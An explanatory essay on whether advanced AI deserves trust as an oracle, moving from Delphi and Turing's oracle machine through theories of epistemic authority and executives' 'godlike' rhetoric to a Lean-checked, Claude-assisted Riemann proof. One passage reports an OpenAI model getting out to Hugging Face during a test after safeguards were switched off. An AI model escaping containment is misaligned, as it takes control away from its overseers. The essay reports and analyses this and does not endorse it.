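# Advanced AI as an oracle: claims of godlike knowledge and the evidence for them

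## What an oracle is, and what makes a source an authority

An oracle is a source that people consult and believe without seeing how it reaches its answers. In ancient Greece, the word meant a priestess or priest through whom people believed a god spoke, and also the place where this happened. Computer scientists later borrowed the word for an imaginary device that is never wrong. Scientists, executives and critics now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes along with "godlike", when they imagine a system that knows so much that people would have to trust its answers. AI researchers also use it more narrowly to mean a system that answers questions and takes no other action.

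### Delphi and divination by chance

The most famous Greek oracle was at Delphi, where a priestess called the Pythia took questions from cities, kings and private people for more than a thousand years, until the late fourth century AD. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari describe in *The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026) how she entered a trance and conveyed answers from Apollo, the god of prophecy. The people who consulted her could not inspect how an answer came about, and they did not need to, because they believed it on the grounds that it came from Apollo.

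Oracles in other traditions have no speaker. The Ram Shalaka oracle draws on the Ramcharitmanas, a sixteenth-century Hindu retelling of the epic Ramayana. It uses a grid with 15 rows of 15 squares. The questioner touches one square at random, then counts onward from it by a set rule that picks out a verse, and takes the verse as the answer. In Christian bibliomancy, a person opens the Bible at random and interprets the passage they find.

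These procedures are public and the counting rule is simple, but nobody can explain why the square under a finger should have anything to do with the question. Keane and Tewari think the missing explanation is part of what gives such techniques their authority. It is easy to confuse knowing how a source produces its answers with having a reason to think they are true. A user of the Ram Shalaka grid can follow every step and still have no such reason. Most users of a pocket calculator could not describe its circuits, but they have excellent grounds for trusting its sums.

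### Turing's oracle machine

The word entered computer science in 1939, when Alan Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, imagined a computer with access to "a kind of oracle as it were". This oracle could solve any problem of a certain class, which Turing called number-theoretic. Such a problem comes down to whether a statement of the following form is true:

*For every natural number x there is a natural number y such that φ(x, y) = 0.*

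Here φ is a function whose value anyone can calculate from x and y by following a fixed recipe. Many famous questions fit this form. Turing mentioned Fermat's last theorem, and he worked through the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. He reduced it to asking whether, for every whole number T, some whole number M makes a calculable quantity B(M, T) larger than a fixed multiple of T. A person could calculate B for any given pair of numbers but could not get through the infinitely many values of T, whereas the oracle would answer the whole question in one step.

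In Turing's model, an ordinary computer follows a table that determines its next move from its current state and the symbol it is reading. An oracle machine also follows a table, except in one special state. When it enters that state with a suitable formula on its tape, the oracle determines its next move, sending it into one state if the corresponding statement is true and another if it is false. The machine then goes back to following its table.

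Turing said of the oracle only that "it cannot be a machine". He had already proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will go on printing digits forever. He also showed how to turn any such question into a number-theoretic one, which the oracle could answer. If the oracle were a machine, it would therefore do what he had proved no machine could do.

Turing proved that even with an oracle that never errs about number theory, no machine can determine for every such oracle machine whether it will go on printing 0s and 1s forever. Suppose some oracle machine could. One could then list every oracle machine that prints forever, and build a new one whose first digit differs from the first digit of machine 1, whose second digit differs from the second digit of machine 2, and so on. The new machine also prints forever, so it must be on the list, at some place K. But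 then its Kth digit would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

Turing's oracle never errs because he stipulated that it doesn't. He was using it to sort problems by difficulty, so he could suppose it was right without testing it. No real system comes with that guarantee. An AI system is a program running on a computer, so it isn't an oracle in Turing's sense, though the same may well be true of every human expert. The lack of a guarantee matters more in practice, because it means people have to use evidence to find out how often a real source is right.

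Croesus, who became king of Lydia in 560 BC, seems to have understood this. As Language Log's *"The age of Socratic AI"?* retells the story, he sent envoys to seven oracles to ask, all on the same day, what the king was doing at that moment. Delphi correctly replied that he was making a stew of lamb and tortoise, and Croesus declared Delphi the most accurate. Language Log compares this to the leaderboards on which people now rank chatbots. The test had merit because Croesus knew the right answer, the oracles had no obvious way to learn it, and all seven faced the same question.

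Later he consulted Delphi about a war with Persia. The oracle answered that if he crossed the river Halys, a great empire would fall. He crossed, and his own empire fell. The prophecy would have come true whichever side lost, so the outcome could not count against the oracle. The stew test had also told him little about how well Delphi could predict wars. People make much the same inference when they see an AI system score well on one kind of question and then rely on it for a quite different kind.

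### Transformative AI

Many of the grander comparisons concern AI that does not exist yet. It is often called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published this definition in 2016 to explain which AI work it meant to fund. Luke Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. Some writers use the term for smaller changes, such as those on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, or those AI has already caused.

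Transformative AI is defined by its effects. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* contrasts it with "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which describe what a system can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise mentioned it in 2025 alongside definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%.

The definition of transformative AI therefore doesn't require knowledge. The steam engine helped transform society without any, and AI might bring about a comparable change by doing ordinary work cheaply and in enormous quantity, with roughly the error rate of the people who do it now. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller definition that comes closer to the idea of an oracle. It includes AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that transforms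 society to that degree. But scientists run many experiments because they don't know the answer, and a system that took over their work would presumably have to run experiments too. So evidence that AI would transform society wouldn't show that it deserved to be believed without question.

### What makes a source an authority

Philosophers use a more exact term, "epistemic authority" ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge), for a source that deserves special trust. Such a source is in a much better position than you to know about some subject, and can help you learn the truth about it. A virologist is an epistemic authority on viruses for almost everyone else.

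The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition by another philosopher, Christoph Jäger. A source A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and relative to a goal G, if two things hold:

- S truly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's goals in D with respect to G.
- A has this ability because A really is in a substantially better position in D than S is, at that time, for attaining G.

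The goal G is something like true belief, knowledge or understanding. The word "substantially" excludes trivial differences. If A is right 80% of the time and S 78%, an example from *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), we would not normally call A an authority for S. The gap can also be too large for a layperson to learn much from an expert, because experts rely on background knowledge and technical vocabulary that the layperson may be unable to follow. This is a real possibility with a machine whose reasoning is more advanced than any human's.

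Authority in this sense depends on the person consulting the source, the subject, what the person wants to learn, and the time, so a source can lose it when any of these changes. A grandmother who knows little fish biology can be an authority on how fish breathe for her grandchild, but not for a fish biologist. Expertise is different, because an expert has to know more than most people in the community. A virologist has no special authority on plumbing. One scientist may have more true beliefs about a field while a colleague understands it better, so the right person to consult depends on whether you want a fact or an explanation. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice then tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as your authority on medicine.

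Jäger calls a source an "ultimate" authority in a domain if nobody is better placed than it is, and "unique" if nobody is equally well placed either. A "universal" authority would have authority in every domain, which human authorities normally do not. A machine with godlike knowledge would need to be all three for anyone who asked, whether they wanted facts or understanding.

Being an authority does not make a source infallible. Authority is comparative, so a source could predict earthquakes better than any human and still be wrong about most of them. Turing's oracle, by contrast, makes no mistakes but covers only one class of mathematical problems. The popular picture of an AI oracle combines authority on every subject with the infallibility of Turing's oracle, and these two claims need separate evidence.

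### Being an authority and being taken for one

Some philosophers hold that a source is an authority for you just because you believe it is. Jäger rejects this, partly because it would allow two people to be each other's authority on the same question at the same time. His own definition requires the belief to be true. If it is false, he calls the source a false authority, and *False Authorities* (Jäger 2024) distinguishes several kinds. Quacks wrongly believe they are competent, while charlatans pretend to be competent without believing they are. Unintended false authorities never asked for the role. His example is Uma Narayan, an Indian professor at a Western university, whom students consulted on Indian novels in English and goddess-worship rituals in South India, although neither was her field. The students had extended their justified trust in her to subjects where it was not justified.

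Jäger argues that a genuine authority must be able to help and must use that ability reliably. He therefore counts experts who have the relevant knowledge but systematically deceive the people who rely on them as false authorities too. He declines to set a threshold for reliability, but suggests that it should be above 50%, and considerably higher where a life depends on the answer.

Jäger says that "source" can cover AI systems, though he leaves open whether their authority would derive from that of humans. Others would exclude machines because they think an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange argues that a superior position and reliability matter more, so some AI systems could qualify. He requires sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and a way for users to notice errors. In 2025 he judged that few systems would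 easily pass, though narrow tools for reading medical images came close where clinical trials had validated them and doctors could question odd results. AI has improved a great deal since then, but a more capable model meets only part of this standard, because much of it concerns the checks that people build around the model.

People can err by believing a machine without good reason or by ignoring one that is more reliable than their own judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether people who have correctly identified an authority should let its verdict replace their own reasons (preemption) or add it to those reasons as strong evidence (the total evidence view).

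### Three questions about an AI oracle

The breadth of a system's knowledge is the range of domains it covers, and even a brilliant record in mathematics doesn't show that it knows medicine or politics.

A system's authority depends partly on how reliable it is and whether it can flag its likely errors. A source that is right nine times in ten is much more useful if it can mark the tenth answer as doubtful. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and abstention is declining to answer. The oracle at Delphi neither stated its confidence nor admitted ignorance when it replied to Croesus.

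A person is justified in believing an oracle without checking its answer only if they have evidence that it is reliable on similar questions, and that evidence can't depend on the oracle's own word. The oracle's reliability is not enough. If an oracle is always right, but nobody has tested it or has any other reason to trust it, a person who relies on it completely will do well, but by luck.

People who call an AI godlike or an oracle usually assume that the answer to all three questions is yes. Someone who believes in a god who knows everything and cannot err or deceive can reasonably assume this about that god, because the belief answers all three questions at once and the god's word needs no checking. The questioners at Delphi could reason this way because they thought Apollo was speaking. For a machine that people have built and trained, each answer needs its own evidence.

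## "Godlike": how scientists and executives describe advanced AI

Monotheists usually describe God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly truthful. Someone who calls an AI system "godlike" may mean only one of these, such as its power to affect the world, or how much it would know and how well it would reason. Neither power nor knowledge implies that people should believe what the system tells them, since it might still deceive them.

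Krysta Fauria's *AI Apocalypse?* (AP, August 2025) is a news report on the religious language that surrounds AI. Fauria quotes five people who describe the future of AI in very grand terms and several who find such talk misguided.

### What the speakers claim

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for research that led to today's AI, said, "It really is godlike." Fauria quotes the remark without context, so it is unclear whether Hinton meant power or knowledge, but his other comments are about danger. He hopes that people who know about the risks will press politicians to act. He is asking people to control AI, and nothing in these comments suggests that they should accept its answers without checking them.

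In a 2023 interview with the Financial Times, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". He was explaining that OpenAI's one real product is intelligence, and that ChatGPT and its other offerings are channels to it. He has also said that humans are ceasing to be the smartest thing on the planet. Because this compares AI with humans, it comes fairly close to a claim of authority in Jäger's sense, although being smarter overall doesn't put a system in a better position on every subject.

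Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted since the 1990s that people will merge with machines, makes the broadest claim about knowledge. By 2045, he says, "we'll be able to have expertise in every field". He means people with AI inside them, and he thinks they won't be able to tell which of their thoughts come from their own brains. They couldn't choose whether to accept the AI's answer, as they could with an oracle separate from themselves, because the answer would feel like their own opinion.

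Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist. He thinks modern technology has "an apocalyptic dimension" and that it would be strange not to relate it to the Bible. This is again a claim about power. If the comparison also bears on trust, it is a warning, because the Antichrist in Christian tradition is a deceiver whom many people wrongly believe.

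Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the plainer term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he likened such AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicted that, if everything went right, humanity would defeat most diseases and billions of people would escape poverty. His comparison implies great knowledge as well as power, but human geniuses often disagree, and their colleagues still ask for evidence.

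Hinton, Thiel and Amodei are therefore talking mainly about power, Altman about intelligence, and Kurzweil about both. In the words AP quotes, none of the five says that people would have to accept an AI's answers. The sample is small, a journalist chose it for an article about religion, and any of the five may have discussed trust elsewhere. But it suggests that "godlike" mostly refers to power, and that listeners add the idea of an oracle people must believe.

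The sceptics in the report object for different reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained that people who talk about building "one true AI" sound as if they think they are creating God, though he was promoting Meta's own AI at the time. Dylan Baker, a former Google employee who now works at the Distributed AI Research Institute, blames science fiction and compares the believers to cult members who have billions of dollars to spend on their ideas.

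Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife, but he still thinks AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter, eventually signed by more than 33,000 people, to ask the leading laboratories to pause training their systems.

Tegmark also calls the heads of the four big American AI companies "modern-day prophets". According to him, each says the technology is so frightening that they alone must build it. A prophet asks people to believe him because of the god he speaks for. Executives who describe AI as godlike could gain authority in much the same way, even if they never ask anyone to believe what the AI says.

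### Earlier uses of the language

People described AI in religious terms before chatbots existed. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, first noticed this language in the early 2000s and published a book about it, *Apocalyptic AI*, in 2010. The writing he studied reminded him of early Christianity, with the laws of nature replacing God and a similarly glorious future promised at the end. He thinks the language has changed little since then, but that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere".

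"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for revelation. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, points out that people in the ancient world did not see an apocalypse as bad. Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged persecuted people by promising them a new world. Amodei's hopes fit this older meaning better than Hinton's fears do.

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of a coming "singularity". In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good developed the idea that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people needed to make. In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that humanity risked "summoning a demon" by building AI.

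Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, did much to spread the phrase "God-like AI" with a Financial Times essay in April 2023. He thought the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, didn't convey how much was at stake. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. This definition doesn't require the computer's answers to be true. Hogarth was arguing that companies should slow down, so he used the phrase as a warning rather than as a reason to trust such a computer's answers. A few months later the British government put him in charge of its new Frontier AI Taskforce.

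### Who gains from the language

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, criticized this way of talking in December 2025. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that when executives say their technology might destroy humanity, they direct attention to a distant catastrophe and away from harms AI already causes, such as the automated surveillance of warehouse workers. In his view, they also present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, the only people who understand the danger well enough to handle it, and to play that role they need enormous investment, light regulation and control over the decisions.

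O'Sullivan adds that the builders make the technology seem inevitable. Since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks such a date is convenient because it is near enough to justify investment now but too far away for anyone to be held to account. A company that expects to lose the race can also always point to a less careful rival as a reason to hurry.

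This is rather weak evidence about motives. A person who sincerely thought that superintelligence was dangerous but inevitable might also want to build it first, so the behaviour O'Sullivan describes fits sincere belief as well as strategy. His point about consequences doesn't depend on motives, because a few companies would gain power if the public came to think that only they could manage the technology.

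In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball focuses on why audiences believe the speakers. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Ball objects that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from, because people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. He blames the industry for cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and he thinks its leaders have come to believe the myth themselves.

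A month earlier, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) had given an example of this deference. The American senator Bernie Sanders said on television that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings. Sanders was treating AI researchers as epistemic authorities, but authority holds only within a domain. Someone who builds language models knows far more than the public about how to train them, but may not know much about the chance of human extinction, which also depends on governments, armies and the behaviour of other companies. Ball applies the same standard to optimists. When Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, Ball would rather hear from people who develop drugs.

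Ball also dislikes language that turns AI into an independent being. During a test in 2026, an OpenAI model got out to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many news outlets reported that it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. Calling the model rogue makes it easy to overlook the engineers' part. Still, their mistakes don't show that the model was harmless, since it had to be capable of using the opening they left.

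Other arguments don't depend on whether the warnings are true. In *AI's existential crisis*, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) say that companies are warning of existential risks from their own technology, and that the public, which funds it, should demand more than promises of economic growth. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power over the human future, whether or not AI leads to extinction. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects to presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption, because people who accept that choice overlook data centres and military AI while executives get rich.

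The executives have a lot of money at stake. Geraci told AP that twenty years ago the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money", whereas Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now a public company worth $1 trillion.

If these companies have been using such language to win public authority, they have not had much success. In a survey that Anthropic published, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose holding the companies legally liable for harm. The language may work better on investors and governments.

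### Speculation in the academic literature

Executives give interviews partly to promote their companies, so academic journals might be more cautious. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) checks this by reviewing peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

On 27 September 2024, three researchers searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. The search produced 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 of these after reading the abstracts, and 81 met their criteria after a full reading. At least two of the researchers read each paper and used a coding sheet to record how it defined AI and linked AI to risk, how it handled time and probability, and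 whether it discussed the economic, material and political conditions that AI depends on.

Bareis and colleagues found that "a considerable proportion" of the papers tied the loss of human control to mental states such as consciousness or sentience. One author expected AI to form motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Another divided the future into the periods before and after AI becomes self-conscious. Such authors tended to assume that AI would reach these states, without showing how, and Bareis and colleagues describe the confidence of some papers as "quasi-messianic". Almost none of the papers discussed conditions such as the supply of chips or the ownership of data centres. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that limited resources and the laws of physics would slow any rapid growth in machine intelligence, and that extraordinary claims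 of such growth need extraordinary evidence.

The review mostly lacks counts. For example, the researchers describe "some" papers as messianic without giving a number. Because they searched for words like "extinction", their sample can't show how common such speculation is among AI researchers in general. They also left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, and they acknowledge that critics of these ideas seem to publish outside the two databases. The sample ends in September 2024, so it misses two years of rapid progress.

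Their criticism also fits some of the papers better than others. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose work is in the sample, defines dangerous AI by its abilities, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science. A system could have all these abilities without being conscious. Consciousness doesn't settle whether a system should be believed either, since conscious beings are often wrong and a reference book can be reliable without being conscious.

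The most useful finding about authority is that many of the papers gave probabilities or dates. One author, for example, put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures seem objective and precise, and that readers come to regard the people who give them as experts on the future. This may have happened with Hubinger's 10%, since Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at it. A single number with no method behind it is no reason to give its author special trust, but a stated probability is still more useful than a vague warning, because other people can dispute it and, over many such forecasts, check how accurate the forecaster is.

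### Replies to the critics

A speaker's financial interest affects how strongly a claim counts as evidence, not whether it is true. A claim is strong evidence when the speaker would be much more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. If an executive would call the company's product godlike in either case, the remark is no evidence either way, and a listener should judge the product on the other evidence rather than conclude that it is weak.

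Warnings of catastrophe also may not always help the companies. Ball suggests that alarm can help sell the technology, because anything that could end civilisation must be very powerful. But the same warnings have led to attempts at regulation. Bareis and colleagues describe a California bill, co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety, that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable for harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. O'Sullivan himself notes that an American executive order placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a strategy for avoiding regulation, although large companies may be able to comply with such rules more easily than small competitors.

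Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, and he called it godlike afterwards. Coxon left Anthropic. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, so in Jäger's terms they are not charlatans. They could still be wrong about their ability to predict the future of AI, and resigning is not evidence either way.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has replied to a more sweeping doubt raised by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, his colleague at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She argued that nobody has a rational basis for worrying that AI will soon become smarter than people. In her view, the worry assumes that machines will learn to build smarter machines, but nobody can say exactly what operations that would require. If anyone could, she argued, they would already have built such a machine.

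Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that Hattiangadi's argument would count equally against worrying about any future invention, because the only fact about AI it uses is that the technology doesn't exist yet. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, which nobody yet knew how to build. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was justified and the warning to Roosevelt had no rational basis.

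This seems right, but it defeats only one general argument for ignoring predictions about superintelligence. It gives no reason to believe them, and for that Häggström refers readers to technical research on whether AI could speed up its own development. It also does not answer O'Sullivan or Ball, whose main complaints concern who benefits from the predictions and why people believe them. The Rutherford story slightly supports Ball, because Rutherford knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive and was still wrong about what others would do with it. Szilard deserved a hearing because he had a mechanism that other physicists could examine.

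### What AI company staff and the public expect

People inside AI companies may know something outsiders don't, or they may be too close to the technology to judge it well. The economists Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups for Anthropic in *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

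According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, in August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees. Both groups said when they thought AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Employees could not choose "don't know" but could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%.

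The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. This is some evidence that the staff aren't simply exaggerating, because people who exaggerate would probably overstate AI's present abilities too. However, people can check claims about the present but not yet those about 2030.

Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, while 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. The staff may be seeing early what others will see later, but they may also do work that suits AI unusually well, or have joined Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress. The survey can't separate these explanations, and many of the staff presumably also have a financial stake in the company's success.

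The 91% were predicting what AI will be able to do. Even if they turn out to be right, a system could make a Nobel-level discovery while getting many other things wrong. Scientists accept such discoveries after other researchers have tested them.

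## The Riemann hypothesis: an answer that is checked but not understood

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. By the end of the next day, other people had established that the proof was correct, though none of them could explain it. The proof is probably the closest AI has come to an oracle's answer, because it settled a major question by reasoning that no human had followed.

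### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis bears on prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which no smaller whole number divides except 1. Primes appear at irregular intervals, but on average they thin out steadily, so a formula can estimate how many there are up to a given size. The usual formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error in such estimates grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this is the best possible limit on the error.

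Bernhard Riemann studied the primes through the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, its value is an infinite sum:

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …*

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is called the real part. It is easy to show that the function equals zero at every negative even number. It also equals zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that these all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line on a graph of the complex numbers. Each of these zeros corresponds to a ripple in the distribution of the primes, and a zero off the line would mean a larger ripple and worse estimates.

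Riemann remarked in 1859 that this was "very probably" true, as *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts, and most mathematicians came to assume it. Computers can locate individual zeros, but there are infinitely many, so only a proof could settle the matter.

The proof's conclusion therefore surprised nobody, but its timing was unexpected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In August 2026, Scientific American had described the hypothesis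 as "no closer to being solved" than a week before.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. There was no paper. He had written versions of the proof, but Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it took up more than 250,000 pages. The code also proves the same statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

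Alpöge took an active part in the work. In a passage of the note quoted at length in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he says that he planned to combine two quite different ideas he had seen together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a comparable situation in the real problem. He says that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and "began to leave me in awe". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

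Alpöge's awe resembles the "godlike" language of other people who build AI. But other mathematicians could accept the theorem without sharing his awe or taking his word for what Claude had done.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that an expert can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 an Anthropic model produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

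Leo de Moura, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, introduced Lean in 2013. More than 700 people have since contributed to its mathematical library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can use any of them without proving the theorems again.

A small theorem shows how the checking works: the square of an odd number is odd. Someone first has to define "odd" for Lean. A whole number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The proof then goes as follows:

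1. Take any odd number n. By the definition, there is a whole number a such that n = 2a + 1.
2. To show that n × n is odd, the proof has to supply a whole number k for which (2a + 1)(2a + 1) = 2k + 1.
3. The proof supplies k = 2a² + 2a.
4. Lean multiplies out both sides. Each comes to 4a² + 4a + 1, so they are equal and nothing remains to prove.

If n is 7, for example, then a is 3 and k is 24, and 49 does equal 2 × 24 + 1. If the author had supplied k = 2a² + a in the third step, the right-hand side would be 4a² + 2a + 1, which differs from the left-hand side, and Lean would reject the proof. Finding the correct k takes a little ingenuity, but Lean tests only whether it works, regardless of whether a professor, a student or an AI thought of it.

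Lean turns the finished proof into one long expression and passes it to a small program called the kernel. The kernel treats each mathematical statement as a type, somewhat like the types that distinguish numbers from text in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. It accepts the proof if the object's type matches the theorem. If the kernel works properly, the rest of Lean, including the tools that help people search for proofs, could contain many mistakes without letting a false theorem through.

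The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of steps like these. A person who spent one minute on each line, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 97 years to read it.

### The Lean community's four criteria

"Lean accepted it" can still mislead, especially when an AI wrote the code. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any such proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker. On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and its library answered all four in the proof's favour. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*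 (2026), expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Buzzard illustrates the danger of a wrong statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. He gives a few lines of Lean that seem to state it. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the lines state something false. An expert can spot this quickly, but other statements are much harder to check. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He also counted about 38 results in OpenAI's October release whose Lean code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying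 paper, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was in a much better position, because mathematicians had already written the formal statement for Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement. Since it was older than the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

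Lean compiles the code by checking every file and reporting an error wherever a step fails. This can take a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On the day the Riemann proof was announced, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules, or files, compiled without an error. Within a day, dozens of other people had reported the same result.

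Code that compiles may still prove the wrong thing. It could redefine a term so that a theorem with an impressive name becomes trivial, or it could assume what it was supposed to prove. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this file with Alpöge's code and confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland also listed the axioms, which are the statements the proof assumes without proving, and found only Lean's three standard ones. Mathematicians routinely make these assumptions, which let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and count related objects as one.

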